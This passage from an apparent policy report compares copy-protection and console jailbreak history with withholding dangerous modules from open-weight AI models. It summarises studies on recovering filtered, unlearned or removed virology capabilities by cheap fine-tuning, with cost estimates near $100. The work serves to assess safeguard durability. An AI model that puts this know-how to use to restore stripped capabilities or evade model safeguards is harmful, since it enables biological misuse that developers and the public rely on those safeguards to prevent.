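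With the master table, the attacker can do everything the licensing authority can, including making keys for devices that don't exist. Revocation fails because the attacker can always make a key that isn't on the blacklist. Crosby and colleagues proved that the weakness follows from the way the devices exchange keys, so choosing a different secret table would not have prevented it. The designers had told Crosby and colleagues that the circuit needed to have fewer than 10,000 logic gates to keep it cheap. Crosby and colleagues estimated that standard cryptography would have fitted in 30,000.

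Another cryptographer, Niels Ferguson, said in 2001 that an experienced person could recover the master key in about two weeks. He told IT World Canada (2001) that he would not publish his method because he feared prosecution in the United States. None of this appears to have changed the film industry's plans, according to Princeton CITP's *HDCP Could Have Been Better* (2006).

In September 2010 somebody posted the master key online. Silicon UK dates the first reports to 14 September and Intel's confirmation to 16 September. Intel said it was still investigating how anyone had obtained the key, so it is unclear whether the person responsible used the 2001 attack or copied the key from somebody inside the industry.

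HDCP lasted nine years, although experts thought they could break it in weeks. One likely reason is that few people needed to break it. By 2007 they could already copy films from the disc, which is more convenient than capturing the signal from a cable. A DVD decryption program also works on any computer, whereas exploiting the HDCP key would take custom hardware, according to a view Schneier (2010) relayed in *Master HDCP Key Cracked*. HDCP could therefore have been broken with little effort throughout those years, even though it appeared to be holding.

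HDCP stayed in use after the leak. According to TechSpot, Intel told reporters that several hundred licensed companies would keep using it and that the law offered remedies against anyone who sold a device to defeat it. Princeton CITP's *Understanding the HDCP Master Key Leak* called the system "a dead letter" for security but expected little change for consumers, since electronics makers would keep buying licences. HDCP version 2, examined in Cryptography Engineering's *A cryptanalysis of HDCP v2.1* (2012), is a separate protocol that can protect new equipment but not devices that use only version 1.

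### Denuvo and the value of twelve weeks

The makers of CSS, AACS and HDCP hoped to prevent copying for as long as people used the formats. Denuvo, which publishers add to PC games, is meant only to delay it, because a large share of a game's sales come soon after release. In a research presentation, IBS (2020) noted that people can copy a film by recording it as it plays, but a game responds to the player, so pirates have to alter its code. IBS found that Denuvo could delay this by up to a year.

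William Volckmann, an economist at the University of North Carolina, measured how much a delay in cracking is worth to game publishers. According to Heise's *Copy protection for games does not have to last long*, he studied 86 games with Denuvo released on the online shop Steam between September 2014 and the end of 2022. Publishers rarely disclose weekly sales, so he estimated them from Steam reviews and active player counts, according to KitGuru's *Study shows Denuvo is only effective up to 12 weeks after release*. He then compared the sales of games after they were cracked with those of similar games that had not yet been cracked.

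This comparison would be misleading if crackers cracked the most popular games first, because cracked and uncracked games would then also differ in popularity. Volckmann looked for characteristics that predicted a fast crack and found none. Expensive games and games with good user ratings were not cracked sooner than others. He may have missed something that matters to crackers, such as which version of Denuvo a game used, but the result makes it more plausible that the cracks caused the difference in sales.

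The loss depended heavily on timing. WN Hub's *Cracking Denuvo protection in the release week results in a 20% drop* (2024) gives these estimates:

| Time of the crack | Estimated loss of total revenue |
|---|---|
| Release week | About 20% |
| Six weeks after release | About 5% |
| Twelve weeks after release | Near zero |

On these figures, a game that would otherwise earn $50 million loses about $10 million if somebody cracks it in the first week and about $2.5 million if the crack takes six weeks. Volckmann also found almost no loss when publishers removed Denuvo themselves after twelve weeks (Tom's Hardware, *Publishers face 20% game revenue reduction if Denuvo DRM is cracked quickly*). He saw little reason to keep it longer than three months, because it had technical side effects and players disliked it. The estimates apply to games whose publishers thought Denuvo worth paying for, and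 a small game with few potential pirates might lose much less.

Games need protection for an unusually short time, because a publisher earns most of a game's revenue by the twelfth week. A virology module would be about as dangerous after twelve weeks as on the first day, so delaying its return is useful mainly if somebody uses the time, for instance to improve screening of synthetic DNA orders.

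### Denuvo in 2025 and 2026

Soon afterwards, Denuvo became much less able to provide even this delay. In late 2025 a cracker known as voices38 began to defeat its newer versions, starting with games such as *Doom: The Dark Ages*, according to Outlook Respawn. Others developed a different method that uses a hypervisor, a layer of software that runs beneath the operating system. Denuvo's code stays in the game and still checks the computer, but the hypervisor returns false results, so the game runs as if it were a paid copy.

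By late April 2026, several outlets had reported that pirates had cracked or bypassed every single-player game protected by Denuvo, except those for virtual reality headsets. HotHardware reported that the protection on some releases now lasted hours instead of weeks. Fontana (2026), in *Denuvo cracked*, traced the news to FitGirl, a well-known distributor of pirated games. TechSpot listed *Resident Evil Requiem* and *Crimson Desert* among the major games whose protection pirates defeated within hours.

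This kind of bypass is less useful to pirates than an ordinary crack. The FPS Review's *Denuvo Has Been Broken* explains that users usually have to turn off Secure Boot and other Windows protections and give the hypervisor almost unrestricted access to their machine, which exposes them to malicious software. Some people will decide that a free game isn't worth the risk. Volckmann's 20% figure may therefore overstate what publishers lose to these bypasses, and his data end in 2022, before the bypasses appeared.

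Irdeto, the company that owns Denuvo, responded by promising updated versions for the affected games. TweakTown's *Hypervisor-based bypasses defeat Denuvo with day-zero cracks* listed possible measures, including checks for an unfamiliar hypervisor, and described Irdeto's likely aim as keeping games uncracked for weeks or months again. FitGirl suggested that Irdeto might make games renew their licence online every day, which would inconvenience paying customers and might not work.

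In September 2026 the company also sued voices38 over cracks for 26 games (VGC, *Denuvo sues game hacker for releasing ‘cracks’ for 26 games*, 2026). It first had to find out who voices38 was (McNally, *Denuvo sues voices38 over 26 alleged game cracks*, 2026). By 28 September DenuvOwO, a group that had been publishing many hypervisor bypasses, had announced that it was stopping. Sobiraj (2026), in *DenuvOwO Cracks gehören nun offenkundig der Geschichte an*, linked the decision to Irdeto's attempt to identify voices38 through the court. The lawsuit seems to have deterred people it did not name, though anyone who had already downloaded their bypasses could keep and share them.

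### Music without locks and games on servers

Music sellers stopped copy-protecting downloads. In February 2007 Apple's chief executive, Steve Jobs, argued in an open letter, *Thoughts on Music*, that copy protection did little for record companies because they sold more than 90% of their music on CDs without it. Anyone who wanted an unprotected song could copy it from a CD. Protection also annoyed paying customers, because songs from Apple's iTunes store wouldn't play on other companies' portable players. This tied customers to Apple, which gave the record companies a commercial reason to drop protection. EMI agreed to sell unprotected songs through iTunes in April 2007, and in 2009 Apple removed protection from the rest of its music catalogue.

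Similarly, if a comparable virology model is freely available elsewhere, withholding the module inconveniences legitimate users and protects very little.

Streaming services also returned control to the seller. They keep their catalogues on their own servers, so they can cut off a customer who stops paying. But the customer's device still has to decrypt each film or song it plays, and IBS lists "stream ripping" (recording the output of a legal service) among the methods of piracy. A streaming company therefore has much better control over access to its catalogue than over a film it has already sent.

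Publishers can withhold more of an online game from customers, because the program that runs the game's world and coordinates its players may stay on a server. IBS suggests that online play and frequent updates make piracy less practical. Rüegg (2024) notes that publishers also use online requirements to protect single-player games. A cracker can remove the check if the server only confirms that the customer has paid, but someone has to write a replacement for any necessary part of the game that the server runs.

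Among these products, the server program missing from an online game is the closest parallel to a withheld module. Outsiders can sometimes replace such a program. Volunteers have written substitute servers for *World of Warcraft*, which normally depends on its publisher's machines. They had to reconstruct how the server behaved, which is a different kind of work from finding a key.

### A record made mostly of failures

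The four systems failed in different ways, and their owners had different options afterwards:

| System | Launch | First public break | What failed | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSS (DVDs) | About 1996 | 1999 | Weak cipher with short keys | None |
| AACS (HD DVD and Blu-ray) | First discs in April 2006 | December 2006 | Software players exposed keys in memory | New discs only, until another key leaked |
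| HDCP 1 (video cables) | Specification dated February 2000 | September 2010, after warnings in 2001 | All device keys came from one linear master table | None; version 2 is a new protocol |
| Denuvo (PC games) | In use by September 2014 | Different for each game, from hours to about a year after release | Checks ran on the customer's own computer | New versions for later or updated games |

This table does not show that all copy protection fails. The systems in it are well known partly because people broke them, and news sites don't report that a lock has survived for another year. Some systems probably held because they were well made, while others may have held only because nobody wanted what they protected. The virtual reality games whose protection was still intact in April 2026 could belong to either group, since their protection may be harder to bypass but they also have a much smaller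 audience.

This problem affects a study less if it starts with a set of protected products rather than a set of famous breaks. Volckmann's sample included games that pirates cracked immediately and games whose protection lasted beyond the twelve weeks that matter to publishers. But the study covers only one copy-protection product, and the success of the hypervisor bypasses shows that a new method can quickly make earlier survival times a poor guide to future ones.

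Public records can also make protection look stronger than it was. SlySoft kept a working AACS key secret until the key was useful, and Ferguson never published his method for recovering the HDCP master key. Somebody may have had the HDCP master key years before it appeared online in 2010.

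## Locks on consoles, phones and paid features

CSS and AACS relied on players that other companies built. A company that makes a game console or a phone has more control, because it chooses the chips, writes the operating system and can send updates for years after the sale. Attackers still broke some of these locks within days, but one lasted more than 12 years.

Most modern consoles and phones start up through a chain of checks. The device first runs the boot ROM, a small program stored permanently in one of its chips. This program checks that the next one carries the maker's digital signature, and so on up to the operating system, which checks every game or app. A signature is a number that only someone with the maker's private key can calculate but that any device can verify. Jailbreaking means defeating one of these checks so that the owner can run software the maker hasn't approved,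 such as a hobbyist's own program ("homebrew"), another operating system such as Linux, or a pirated game.

### Time to the first break

Steil (2010), in *Playstation 3 Hacking*, compared how long such devices lasted and what the people who first broke them wanted. Some of the entries are:

| Device | Year | Time to first break | First hackers' aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| GameCube | 2001 | 12 months | Homebrew |
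| Xbox | 2001 | 4 months | Linux and homebrew |
| PSP | 2004 | 2 months | Homebrew |
| Xbox 360 | 2005 | 12 months | Linux and homebrew |
| PlayStation 3 | 2006 | 4 years | Piracy, at least in part |
| Wii | 2006 | 1 month | Linux |
| iPhone | 2007 | 11 days | Homebrew and use on other phone networks |
| iPad | 2010 | 1 day | Homebrew |

Steil sees a fairly clear link between how good a lock was and how long it lasted, with two exceptions. The GameCube's weak protection lasted a year because most hackers were busy with the more powerful Xbox. The PlayStation 3's protection lasted much longer than its design alone would explain.

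The table's column of aims is open to dispute. Several readers objected that it leaves out a 2006 modification to the Xbox 360's disc drive that let pirates play copied games. One of the console's hackers replied that this was a separate break that didn't let anyone run new programs. Both can be right, since the Xbox 360's protection against piracy failed before its protection against homebrew.

### One secret in every Xbox

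Microsoft built the first Xbox largely from ordinary PC parts. The company hid 512 bytes of startup code, including a decryption key, in a custom chip beside the processor. The chip sent this code to the processor each time the console started, and Microsoft trusted that the connection was too fast to eavesdrop on.

Commercial equipment for monitoring this kind of connection cost more than $25,000. *Keeping Secrets in Hardware* (Huang, 2002) described doing it with a custom circuit board that cost $33 and a programmable chip left over from thesis work at MIT. Every Xbox contained the same key, so reading it from one console exposed all of them. Microsoft had also chosen a cipher that made its check for altered startup code useless.

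Microsoft could not change the chip in consoles it had already sold. It threw away thousands of unused chips and put a corrected version into new consoles, but people found a flaw in that version within weeks. Other hackers found bugs in the Xbox's menu program. Microsoft fixed these with an update, but owners put the old menu program back. Microsoft then blocked the old version, and later a second program with the same bug. A third program with the bug was on game discs that people had already bought, so Microsoft couldn't block it without breaking those games.

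### The PlayStation 3 and Linux

Sony let owners of the PlayStation 3 install Linux through an option called OtherOS. A hypervisor, the kind of layer beneath the operating system that pirates later used against Denuvo, blocked Linux from using some of the console's functions. In September 2009 Sony released a slimmer model without OtherOS. The hacker George Hotz used Linux on an older console to break into the hypervisor, and announced this in January 2010. That April, Sony removed OtherOS from older consoles too, through an update that owners had to install to keep using online features. By August an Australian company was advertising a USB device that let the console run copied games.

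In December 2010 a group called fail0verflow announced that Sony had made an elementary mistake in its signatures. Each signature contains two numbers, r and s. Sony calculated s from a number z derived from the program's contents, the private key d, and a number k that should be random:

s = (z + r·d) / k

The number r depends on k. The signer has to pick a new k each time, but Sony kept using the same one. Two signed programs therefore give two equations with the same two unknowns, which anyone can solve:

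k = (z₁ − z₂) / (s₁ − s₂)

d = (s₁·k − z₁) / r

Suppose r is 3, the first program has z₁ = 15 and s₁ = 9, and the second has z₂ = 7 and s₂ = 7. Then k is 8 / 2 = 4, and the private key d is (36 − 15) / 3 = 7. Real signatures use very large numbers and a form of arithmetic that keeps only remainders, but the reasoning is the same. Anyone who knew d could sign programs that the console would accept as Sony's. Sony changed its keys in later updates, but owners who wanted to keep their consoles open could decline the updates.

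Hackers and journalists at the time blamed the PlayStation 3 break on Sony's removal of OtherOS, the feature that let owners run Linux. GamesIndustry.biz's *Hackers destroy PS3 security in response to OtherOS removal* reported that fail0verflow gave this as its motivation. bushing, marcan and colleagues (2010) argued in *Console Hacking 2010* that the console's security had lasted only 12 months, counting from when Sony closed the console to hobbyists. Steil suggested that nobody would ever have broken it if Sony had kept OtherOS. Owners sued Sony over the removal, and *Console Hacking 2010, PS3 Epic Fail* (2010), a transcript of fail0verflow's talk, became an exhibit in the case.

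There are good reasons to doubt the strong version of this claim. It comes from hobbyists, who had an interest in showing that hobbyists are harmless when companies treat them well. Hotz also used OtherOS as the starting point for the first attack, and the first product that worked for ordinary owners came from a company selling a way to play copied games. According to fail0verflow's *Console Hacking 2015*, practically the only people who used the group's PlayStation 3 work were interested in piracy. The people who break a lock may therefore have quite different aims from the people who use the result.

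### A flaw that Nintendo could not patch

Nintendo released the Switch in March 2017. In April 2018, researchers published a flaw in the boot ROM of its main chip, made by Nvidia. The attack, Fusée Gelée, let an owner take control of the console before it had checked any of Nintendo's software. Parreno (2026), in *PS5 Might Have A Real And Dangerous Jailbreak Coming Soon*, still used it as the standard for a serious console break.

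A boot ROM can't be changed after the chip is made, so no update could repair the roughly 15 million consoles Nintendo had sold by then. Nintendo put corrected chips in new consoles from mid-2018, banned many altered consoles from its online services, and pursued people who sold modification kits. These measures limited the damage, but an early Switch that never goes online remains vulnerable for as long as it works.

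### The Xbox One

Microsoft designed the Xbox One, released in November 2013, to withstand the kind of attack Huang had used. Its most important secrets stay inside the main processor, and everything that leaves the processor is encrypted or checked. Tony Chen, one of the security engineers, explained the design publicly in 2019 (Pure Xbox, 2026), but this apparently did little to help attackers.

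Nobody publicly broke the Xbox One's hardware protection until March 2026, when the security researcher Markus Gaasedelen presented an attack called Bliss. Schneier (2026) relayed in *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked* that the attack disturbs the processor's power supply at two precise moments during startup, so that the processor skips steps that protect it. Finding the right moments took many attempts. Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* put such searches at between about 100,000 and several million restarts.

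TechSpot called Bliss the first public and reproducible breach of the Xbox One's hardware. An earlier attack in 2024 used a software bug to run homebrew in the part of the system that handles apps, and Microsoft fixed the bug with an update. Microsoft can't fix Bliss, because the flaw is in the silicon. But TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked* noted that the attack is limited to the original model and impractical for most people. Microsoft had stopped making Xbox One consoles by the end of 2020, so the lock outlasted the years when piracy could have cost the company much.

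Good engineering helped protect the Xbox One, but its locks probably also lasted because few people needed to break them. From 2016, anyone could pay a small fee to put an ordinary console into a developer mode that ran homebrew but not copied games. Microsoft also released many of its games for Windows, where pirates could copy them more easily.

### iPhones

At first, iPhones were much easier to break than consoles. In 2010 an owner could jailbreak one by visiting a website, but Apple fixed the bug in less than two weeks. Apple's updates were more effective than Microsoft's were for the first Xbox because Apple's servers must approve each installation of an iPhone's operating system. Once Apple stops approving an old version, owners can't go back to it.

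Apple also added protection to its chips, including a separate processor for passcodes and encryption keys from 2013. But in 2019 a researcher published a boot ROM flaw that Apple could not patch, affecting iPhones from the 4s to the X, released between 2011 and 2017. An attacker needed to have the phone and connect it to a computer, and a jailbreak using the flaw stopped working when the phone restarted. Later iPhones didn't have the flaw, so the number of vulnerable phones in use fell as people replaced them.

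Rising prices for new attacks show how much harder the work became. Zerodium, which bought attacks and resold them to government customers, offered up to $1 million in 2015 for a way to take over an iPhone remotely, and up to $2 million in 2019. Apple raised its top base reward to $2 million in 2025. These sums are for attacking someone else's phone without their help, which is harder than jailbreaking one's own, but they explain why a researcher who finds a serious flaw might sell it rather than publish a free jailbreak.

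Public jailbreaks therefore became rare, but government agencies could still get into many phones. In 2016 the FBI paid an outside company to unlock one iPhone 5c that had belonged to a mass murderer. Senator Dianne Feinstein later gave the price as $900,000.

Demand from hobbyists also fell. Apple had opened the App Store in 2008, the year after the first iPhone, and gradually added features that owners had got by jailbreaking, such as better notifications. Since 2015 people have been able to install apps they wrote themselves on their own iPhones without paying. US law is also more tolerant of phone owners than of console owners. *The Jailbreak Floodgates Are Opening for Sony's Playstation* (Hawking, 2026) explains that smartphones have an exemption from the ban on circumventing technical locks, while game consoles have only a narrow one for repairing the disc drive.

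### Updates against faster attackers

Console hackers used to need months to find a new flaw after each update, according to Hawking. This changed in 2026. An attack on the PlayStation 5 that hackers released around the end of September worked on every version of the console's software up to 13.60, which Sony had issued only in July. *Sony Patches PS5 Again* (Harper, 2026) reports that somebody demonstrated a partial break of version 14.20 on 21 October, the day Sony issued it. The break let an outside program run but did not give it control over the whole system.

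VGC's *Sony updates PS5 firmware for the fourth time in six weeks* (2026) counted four updates between 21 October and 3 December. Sony told players they needed the third, from 18 November, to play *Grand Theft Auto VI*. This is a strong incentive to update, because anyone who keeps old software to jailbreak the console misses the game that many people bought it for. At the start of December, the known jailbreaks reportedly still worked only on older versions. Sony also pays people who report flaws. One hacker, Jordy, received $50,000 for a flaw reported in September. According to Parreno, Jordy had decided to publish another attack that month after learning that there would be no reward for it, because someone else had already reported the flaws it used.

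AI certainly helped with an attack on Nintendo's Switch 2, which had been on sale for 16 months. Hajhamid (2026), in *jailbreaking the switch 2*, connected the console to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so it could press buttons, see the screen and restart the machine after a crash. On its own, Codex did not reach the goal Hajhamid had set. The jailbreak took about two weeks of substantial work, and Codex then added new characters to a racing game in a day. The jailbreak lasted only until the owner switched the console off. Doolan (2026), in *Switch 2 Supposedly Jailbroken Via Software-Only Exploit*, reported that Nintendo had withdrawn from its shop a game that the jailbreak depended on, and that an update on 10 November had apparently fixed the underlying flaw. The update came 19 days after Hajhamid announced the jailbreak on social media.

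Hawking suspects that AI also sped up the PlayStation 5 attacks but has no direct evidence. Barr (2026), in *In the Age of Jailbroken Consoles*, gives another reason: Sony angered players by announcing an end to discs for new games by 2028. If AI agents do let more people find flaws, new locks are likely to fail sooner than those on older consoles did. Such agents could also help someone collect virology texts and fine-tune a model on them.

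Most console owners never bypass the lock. Barr expects the vast majority of players to choose whatever is most convenient. When Nintendo had sold 73 million Wii consoles, bushing and colleagues counted a million users of the console's main homebrew program. A lock that a determined person can break within a month may still stop nearly all customers. That is enough for a company that wants to sell games, but not if one customer in a million can do serious harm.

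### Features sold switched off

Some companies ship products with parts disabled because the buyer hasn't paid for them. Chip makers do this because it is cheaper to manufacture one design than several. In 2009 AMD sold processors that had four cores on the chip but only two or three enabled. Some of the disabled cores were defective, but AMD had disabled others only because it needed more of the cheaper model. Owners soon discovered that a setting on certain motherboards turned the extra cores back on. The computer crashed if those cores were defective, but otherwise the owner had the equivalent of a more expensive processor for free.

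AMD left the setting out of its next generation of supporting chips, but board makers added their own versions because customers liked it. A manufacturer can stop owners from turning a disabled core back on by cutting the core's connections with a laser or burning out tiny fuses on the chip. Ordinary owners can't undo that, even though the core is still there.

Nvidia tried to limit one use of its graphics cards, which were scarce in early 2021 because people were buying them to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum. In February it released the RTX 3060, which detected Ethereum mining and ran it at about half speed. Nvidia had said that the card's software, driver and chip worked together to enforce the limit. In March it mistakenly published a test driver without the limit. It withdrew the driver, but people had already copied it, and Nvidia had to release revised cards. By August 2021 a mining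 program had recovered around 70% of full speed on the revised cards, and in May 2022 another recovered all of it.

Ethereum stopped using mining in September 2022, and Nvidia dropped the limit soon afterwards. So the limiter was partly effective for over a year of a shortage that lasted less than two years, and that may have been worth the effort. It could never have been very secure, because the card still had to run games at full speed, and any program that disguised mining well enough as other work would get that speed too.

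Tesla has sold cars with heating elements installed in the rear seats and charged about $300 to switch them on. In 2023 three doctoral students at the Technical University of Berlin and an independent researcher showed how an owner could switch them on without paying. They disturbed the power supply to the entertainment computer's processor as it started up, the same principle Gaasedelen later used on the Xbox One. The attack required soldering skills and about $100 of extra equipment. The researchers said Tesla could not repair the flaw without replacing the hardware.

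In principle, Tesla could still find cars that use options nobody has paid for, since its cars report to its servers. Most owners would also rather pay $300 than take apart the computer of an expensive car. But the difficulty of breaking in doesn't depend on the price of the feature. One successful attack on the computer gives access to every option the car controls locally, so adding more paid features to the same computer gives owners more reason to attack it.

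### Features that stay on the server

An owner can't switch on a feature that the maker never delivered, and must rebuild it or steal it. Volunteers who wanted to run their own version of *World of Warcraft* already had the game's pictures, maps and sounds, because every player's computer needs them, but not the program that controls how monsters behave, who wins a fight and what the winner receives. They worked out what that program did by observing the messages between the official servers and players' computers, and wrote their own program to send similar messages.

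The results were good enough for many people. One unofficial server, Nostalrius, recreated the game as it was in 2006 and had about 150,000 active players when it closed in April 2016 under legal pressure from the publisher, Blizzard. Its popularity showed that people wanted the early game, which Blizzard no longer offered. Blizzard released its own version of it in 2019.

*City of Heroes* came back through stolen or leaked server code. Its publisher, NCSoft, shut down the servers in November 2012. In April 2019, players found out that a small group had been running a private copy based on the original server code for about six years, while most former players believed nobody could play the game any more. The code then became public, and open servers appeared within weeks.

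Publishers sometimes exaggerate how much the server does. *SimCity*, released in March 2013, required a constant internet connection, and Electronic Arts said its servers handled a significant part of the calculations. Within about two weeks, a player altered the game to keep a city running without the servers. Regional features and saving did depend on them, but most of the simulation ran on customers' computers. The company released an offline version a year later.

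Rebuilding a server takes much longer than sharing a key, and the result often differs from the original in small ways. The work also depends on how much evidence remains of the original's behaviour. Volunteers can compare their program with the official servers while they can still connect to them, but anyone who starts after the shutdown has only recordings and memories to work from.

### What the lasting locks had in common

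The Xbox One and recent iPhones keep their secrets inside the processor, which has made attacks slower and more expensive. It also forces an attacker to work on one device at a time. Using Bliss on one console doesn't unlock any others, whereas Huang's key worked for every Xbox. But the maker can't repair a flaw in the hardware, as Nintendo, Apple and Tesla all found.

Updates can fix software flaws if owners install them. Apple can stop people from going back to an old version, and Sony can require an update for a new game. Microsoft reserves a harsher option, warning in its licence that a console may become permanently unusable if its owner tries to get around its restrictions (Kasiya, 2026, *Can Microsoft Brick Your Xbox Series X?*). All of these measures work much better on a device that its owner wants to keep online. A company has still more control over a function that runs only on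 its servers, since it can refuse to serve an altered device.

Locks also seem to last longer when people have a legitimate way to run their own software. The Xbox One had a developer mode, iPhones had the App Store, and the PlayStation 3's lock held until after Sony began to remove Linux support. But these examples can't separate the effect of such outlets from that of good engineering, because Microsoft and Apple improved both at about the same time. The GameCube shows that even a weak lock can last for a while when hackers are more interested in other projects.

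### Where the comparison with AI holds and fails

A developer that deletes a virology module before publishing a model avoids most of these failures. The published file contains no key, no signature check and no disabled part to switch back on. Gaasedelen needed only one flaw because he already had the rest of the Xbox One, whereas a person who has the core must produce the missing weights. The developer's own copy of the module could still leak, as the *City of Heroes* code did, but a few servers are far easier to guard than millions of consoles in people's homes.

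This advantage depends on the module actually being absent. With GRAM, for example, some virology knowledge may remain in the published core. Outsiders can test a developer's claim that a module is absent with a small amount of fine-tuning, much as *SimCity* players tested the publisher's claim by disconnecting the game.

Withheld modules differ from these examples in what it takes to rebuild the missing part. Software can't warm a car seat that has no heating element, and the volunteers behind *World of Warcraft* servers had to work out and write the game's rules themselves. A language model can learn through fine-tuning, which adjusts its weights automatically once somebody has collected suitable texts, so rebuilding a module could take much less labour than rebuilding a game server.

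A rebuilt capability module may be harder to check than a rebuilt game. Players notice at once if a monster walks through a wall, but someone who restores a virology module may not discover that its advice is wrong until an experiment fails.

A restored model also spreads more easily than most hardware attacks. To use Bliss, each owner has to open a console and attach equipment to it, and Hajhamid's jailbreak disappears whenever the Switch 2 loses power. The restored weights are an ordinary file that works for anyone who downloads it and has a powerful enough computer. They spread like a cracked PC game, although producing them is a different kind of task.

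The developer of an open-weight model has no equivalent of Nintendo's 10 November update for the copies people already have. It can't ban those copies from a service, because they run without one. It could offer a better model, as Sony offers new games, but people could take the new model and keep the old one.

Giving vetted users access to the module could reduce their reasons to rebuild it, just as developer mode gave hobbyists less reason to attack the Xbox One. A virologist, for example, could use the developer's hosted version instead. Vetted access would matter even more for a hacking module, because many security professionals and hobbyists would have lawful uses for it. One of them might rebuild the module for their own work and publish it, and criminals could download it, much as pirates used what fail0verflow had released. Slow approval or strict limits on use would make such a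 rebuild more likely.

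## Restoring a missing capability by fine-tuning

Researchers have tested what it costs to restore a missing capability by fine-tuning filtered, modular and unlearned models with up to seven billion parameters. In the largest tests, the computing for one attempt cost about $50 to $120. Not every attempt fully restored the capability, and these prices exclude the work of finding suitable training data.

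### What the core already knows

Fine-tuning a published core takes less compute than training a model from scratch because the core has already learned the language and general science. Suppose a paper explains that a virus enters cells by attaching to a particular protein. The core has already learned about cells, proteins and the usual wording of such a sentence, so the protein's name may be the only word it predicts badly. If the core is good, fine-tuning mostly has to add the missing facts.

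Fine-tuning a downloaded core takes much less training than building a model from scratch, because the core has already been trained on general text. In the GRAM experiments on scientific text, the training data held about 400 times as much general text as virology papers.

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) measured this head start on a very small language model. After ordinary pretraining, the model needed about 75 training steps to learn a simple task it had never practised. When it started from random weights instead, it had still not learned the task after 1,000 steps.

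This is awkward for developers. The general biology that makes a core useful to doctors probably also makes virology quicker to relearn.

### Why unlearned capabilities usually return fastest

An unlearned model has even less to relearn, because it learned the subject before the developer tried to erase it. O'Brien and colleagues compared data filtering with circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble the internal numbers it computes for dangerous text. When they fine-tuned both kinds of model on ordinary encyclopaedia articles, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores on dangerous biology stayed the same. A company that fine-tuned a circuit-broken model on its customer letters might therefore restore the capability by accident.

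In their experiments with children's stories, Roland and colleagues tested recovery by briefly fine-tuning each model on 128 passages from every removed topic. The table gives the compute ratio for those topics before and after fine-tuning. The last column gives the share of lost performance regained, where full recovery means matching the unrestricted model's ratio of 1. The shares are calculated from unrounded ratios.

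| Method | Before | After | Share regained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning (MaxEnt) | 0.84 | 0.98 | 89% |
| Data filtering | 0.78 | 0.87 | 41% |
| GRAM | 0.77 | 0.86 | 38% |
| Adapters on a filtered core | 0.69 | 0.77 | 27% |

Fine-tuning on the same small sample restored nearly all of the missing capability in the unlearned model, but less than half in the others. The adapters seem to resist recovery best, but their core was also the weakest on general stories, so it may have been slower to learn anything.

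Knowledge that leaks into the core makes recovery easier. When the GRAM core never learned from the labelled stories on removed topics, fine-tuning raised its ratio from 0.69 to 0.78. When the core learned from all of them, fine-tuning raised the ratio from 0.89 to 0.97, which is close to having the module back.

An experiment by Rosati and colleagues is an exception to this pattern. They trained a model on a task and then scrubbed the task out. The scrubbed model took about 250 steps to recover, more than three times as long as the model that had never learned the task. Scrubbing can evidently leave a model slow to learn. But the model was very small, the averages come from three runs, and the same researchers found a method that took little compute and made one scrubbed model recover in 25 steps. In tests on larger models, unlearned capabilities have usually come back fastest, though they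 may not always do so.

### Ten thousand steps against Deep Ignorance

Roland and colleagues tested their larger models with a small attack, fine-tuning them on half a million tokens. O'Brien and colleagues used about 600 times as much text against their filtered models, and trained for more steps than any of the ten earlier studies they compared their attack with.

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, filtering dangerous biology out of the data for all but one. They then tested the models with multiple-choice questions on knowledge related to biological weapons. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original test, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. They also made a harder version in which the model judges each answer separately. The filtered models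 did no better than chance on that version, and filtering did not harm their general knowledge.

O'Brien and colleagues attacked the filtered models by training them on scientific text about the missing subject for 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens. They report substantial resistance throughout, whereas safeguards that other researchers had added to finished models failed within several hundred steps.

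Ten thousand steps sounds like a lot, but it is a small amount of computing. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations for each parameter and each token. With computing measured in exaFLOPs, or billions of billions of operations, the two stages compare as follows:

Pretraining: 6 × 6.9 billion × 550 billion ≈ 22,800 exaFLOPs

Attack: 6 × 6.9 billion × 305 million ≈ 12.6 exaFLOPs

The attack therefore used about 0.06% of the computing used to train the model. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one such run takes close to ten hours on a single Nvidia H200 data-centre chip and costs about $50. It concludes that anyone with suitable data could reverse the safeguard for less than $100.

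O'Brien and colleagues report that the models withstood 305 million tokens of training, whereas Maiwald and colleagues treat the same figure as the most that recovery would take. It is safer to conclude that $100 pays for the attack and that full recovery could cost more. It may not cost much more, because O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone able to run 100 steps could run several thousand more at very little extra cost.

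Their result also applies to knowledge rather than behaviour. When they tested models that another team had trained on data without toxic and harmful text, filtering did not consistently make those models harder to corrupt. They hypothesize that this is because a model can be rude or obliging without any specific knowledge, while a fact about a virus is precise and appears in few documents. If they are right, withholding a module could protect virology knowledge but would do little to reduce a model's willingness to help with harmful requests.

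### Evo 2 and knowledge the filter missed

Evo 2 is an open-weight model trained on DNA instead of prose. Its developers left the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes animals, plants and fungi, out of its training data. In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) tested how well this exclusion held up in the seven-billion-parameter version.

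In one test, the model ranked mutated versions of viral proteins by how well they would function. Its score was the correlation between its ranking and laboratory measurements, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. The published model scored 0.034. After 28.9 hours of fine-tuning on an Nvidia H100, it scored 0.164. At the $4 an hour that Maiwald and colleagues use, this fine-tuning would cost about $116.

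The restored score was close to that of ESM-2, a protein model whose developers had not filtered out viruses. But 0.164 is a weak correlation, and ESM-2 is relatively poor at this task. Nobody has an unfiltered Evo 2 to compare with, so we can't tell how much of the lost capability came back. Maiwald and colleagues raise the same objection to an earlier study, by Black and colleagues, that also improved Evo 2 by fine-tuning it on the excluded viruses.

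Wei and colleagues got nearly the same score without fine-tuning the model. They fitted a simple formula to the numbers inside the published model and reached a correlation of about 0.16. Fine-tuning the model first hardly improved this. On a different test, predicting how severe a virus strain is in animals, fine-tuning raised the best result from the internal numbers by only 5%.

Evo 2 had therefore learned something useful about viruses from the genomes left in its training data. Filtering had withheld only part of the capability. The rest was suppressed, so a developer who looked only at the model's ordinary output would have missed it.

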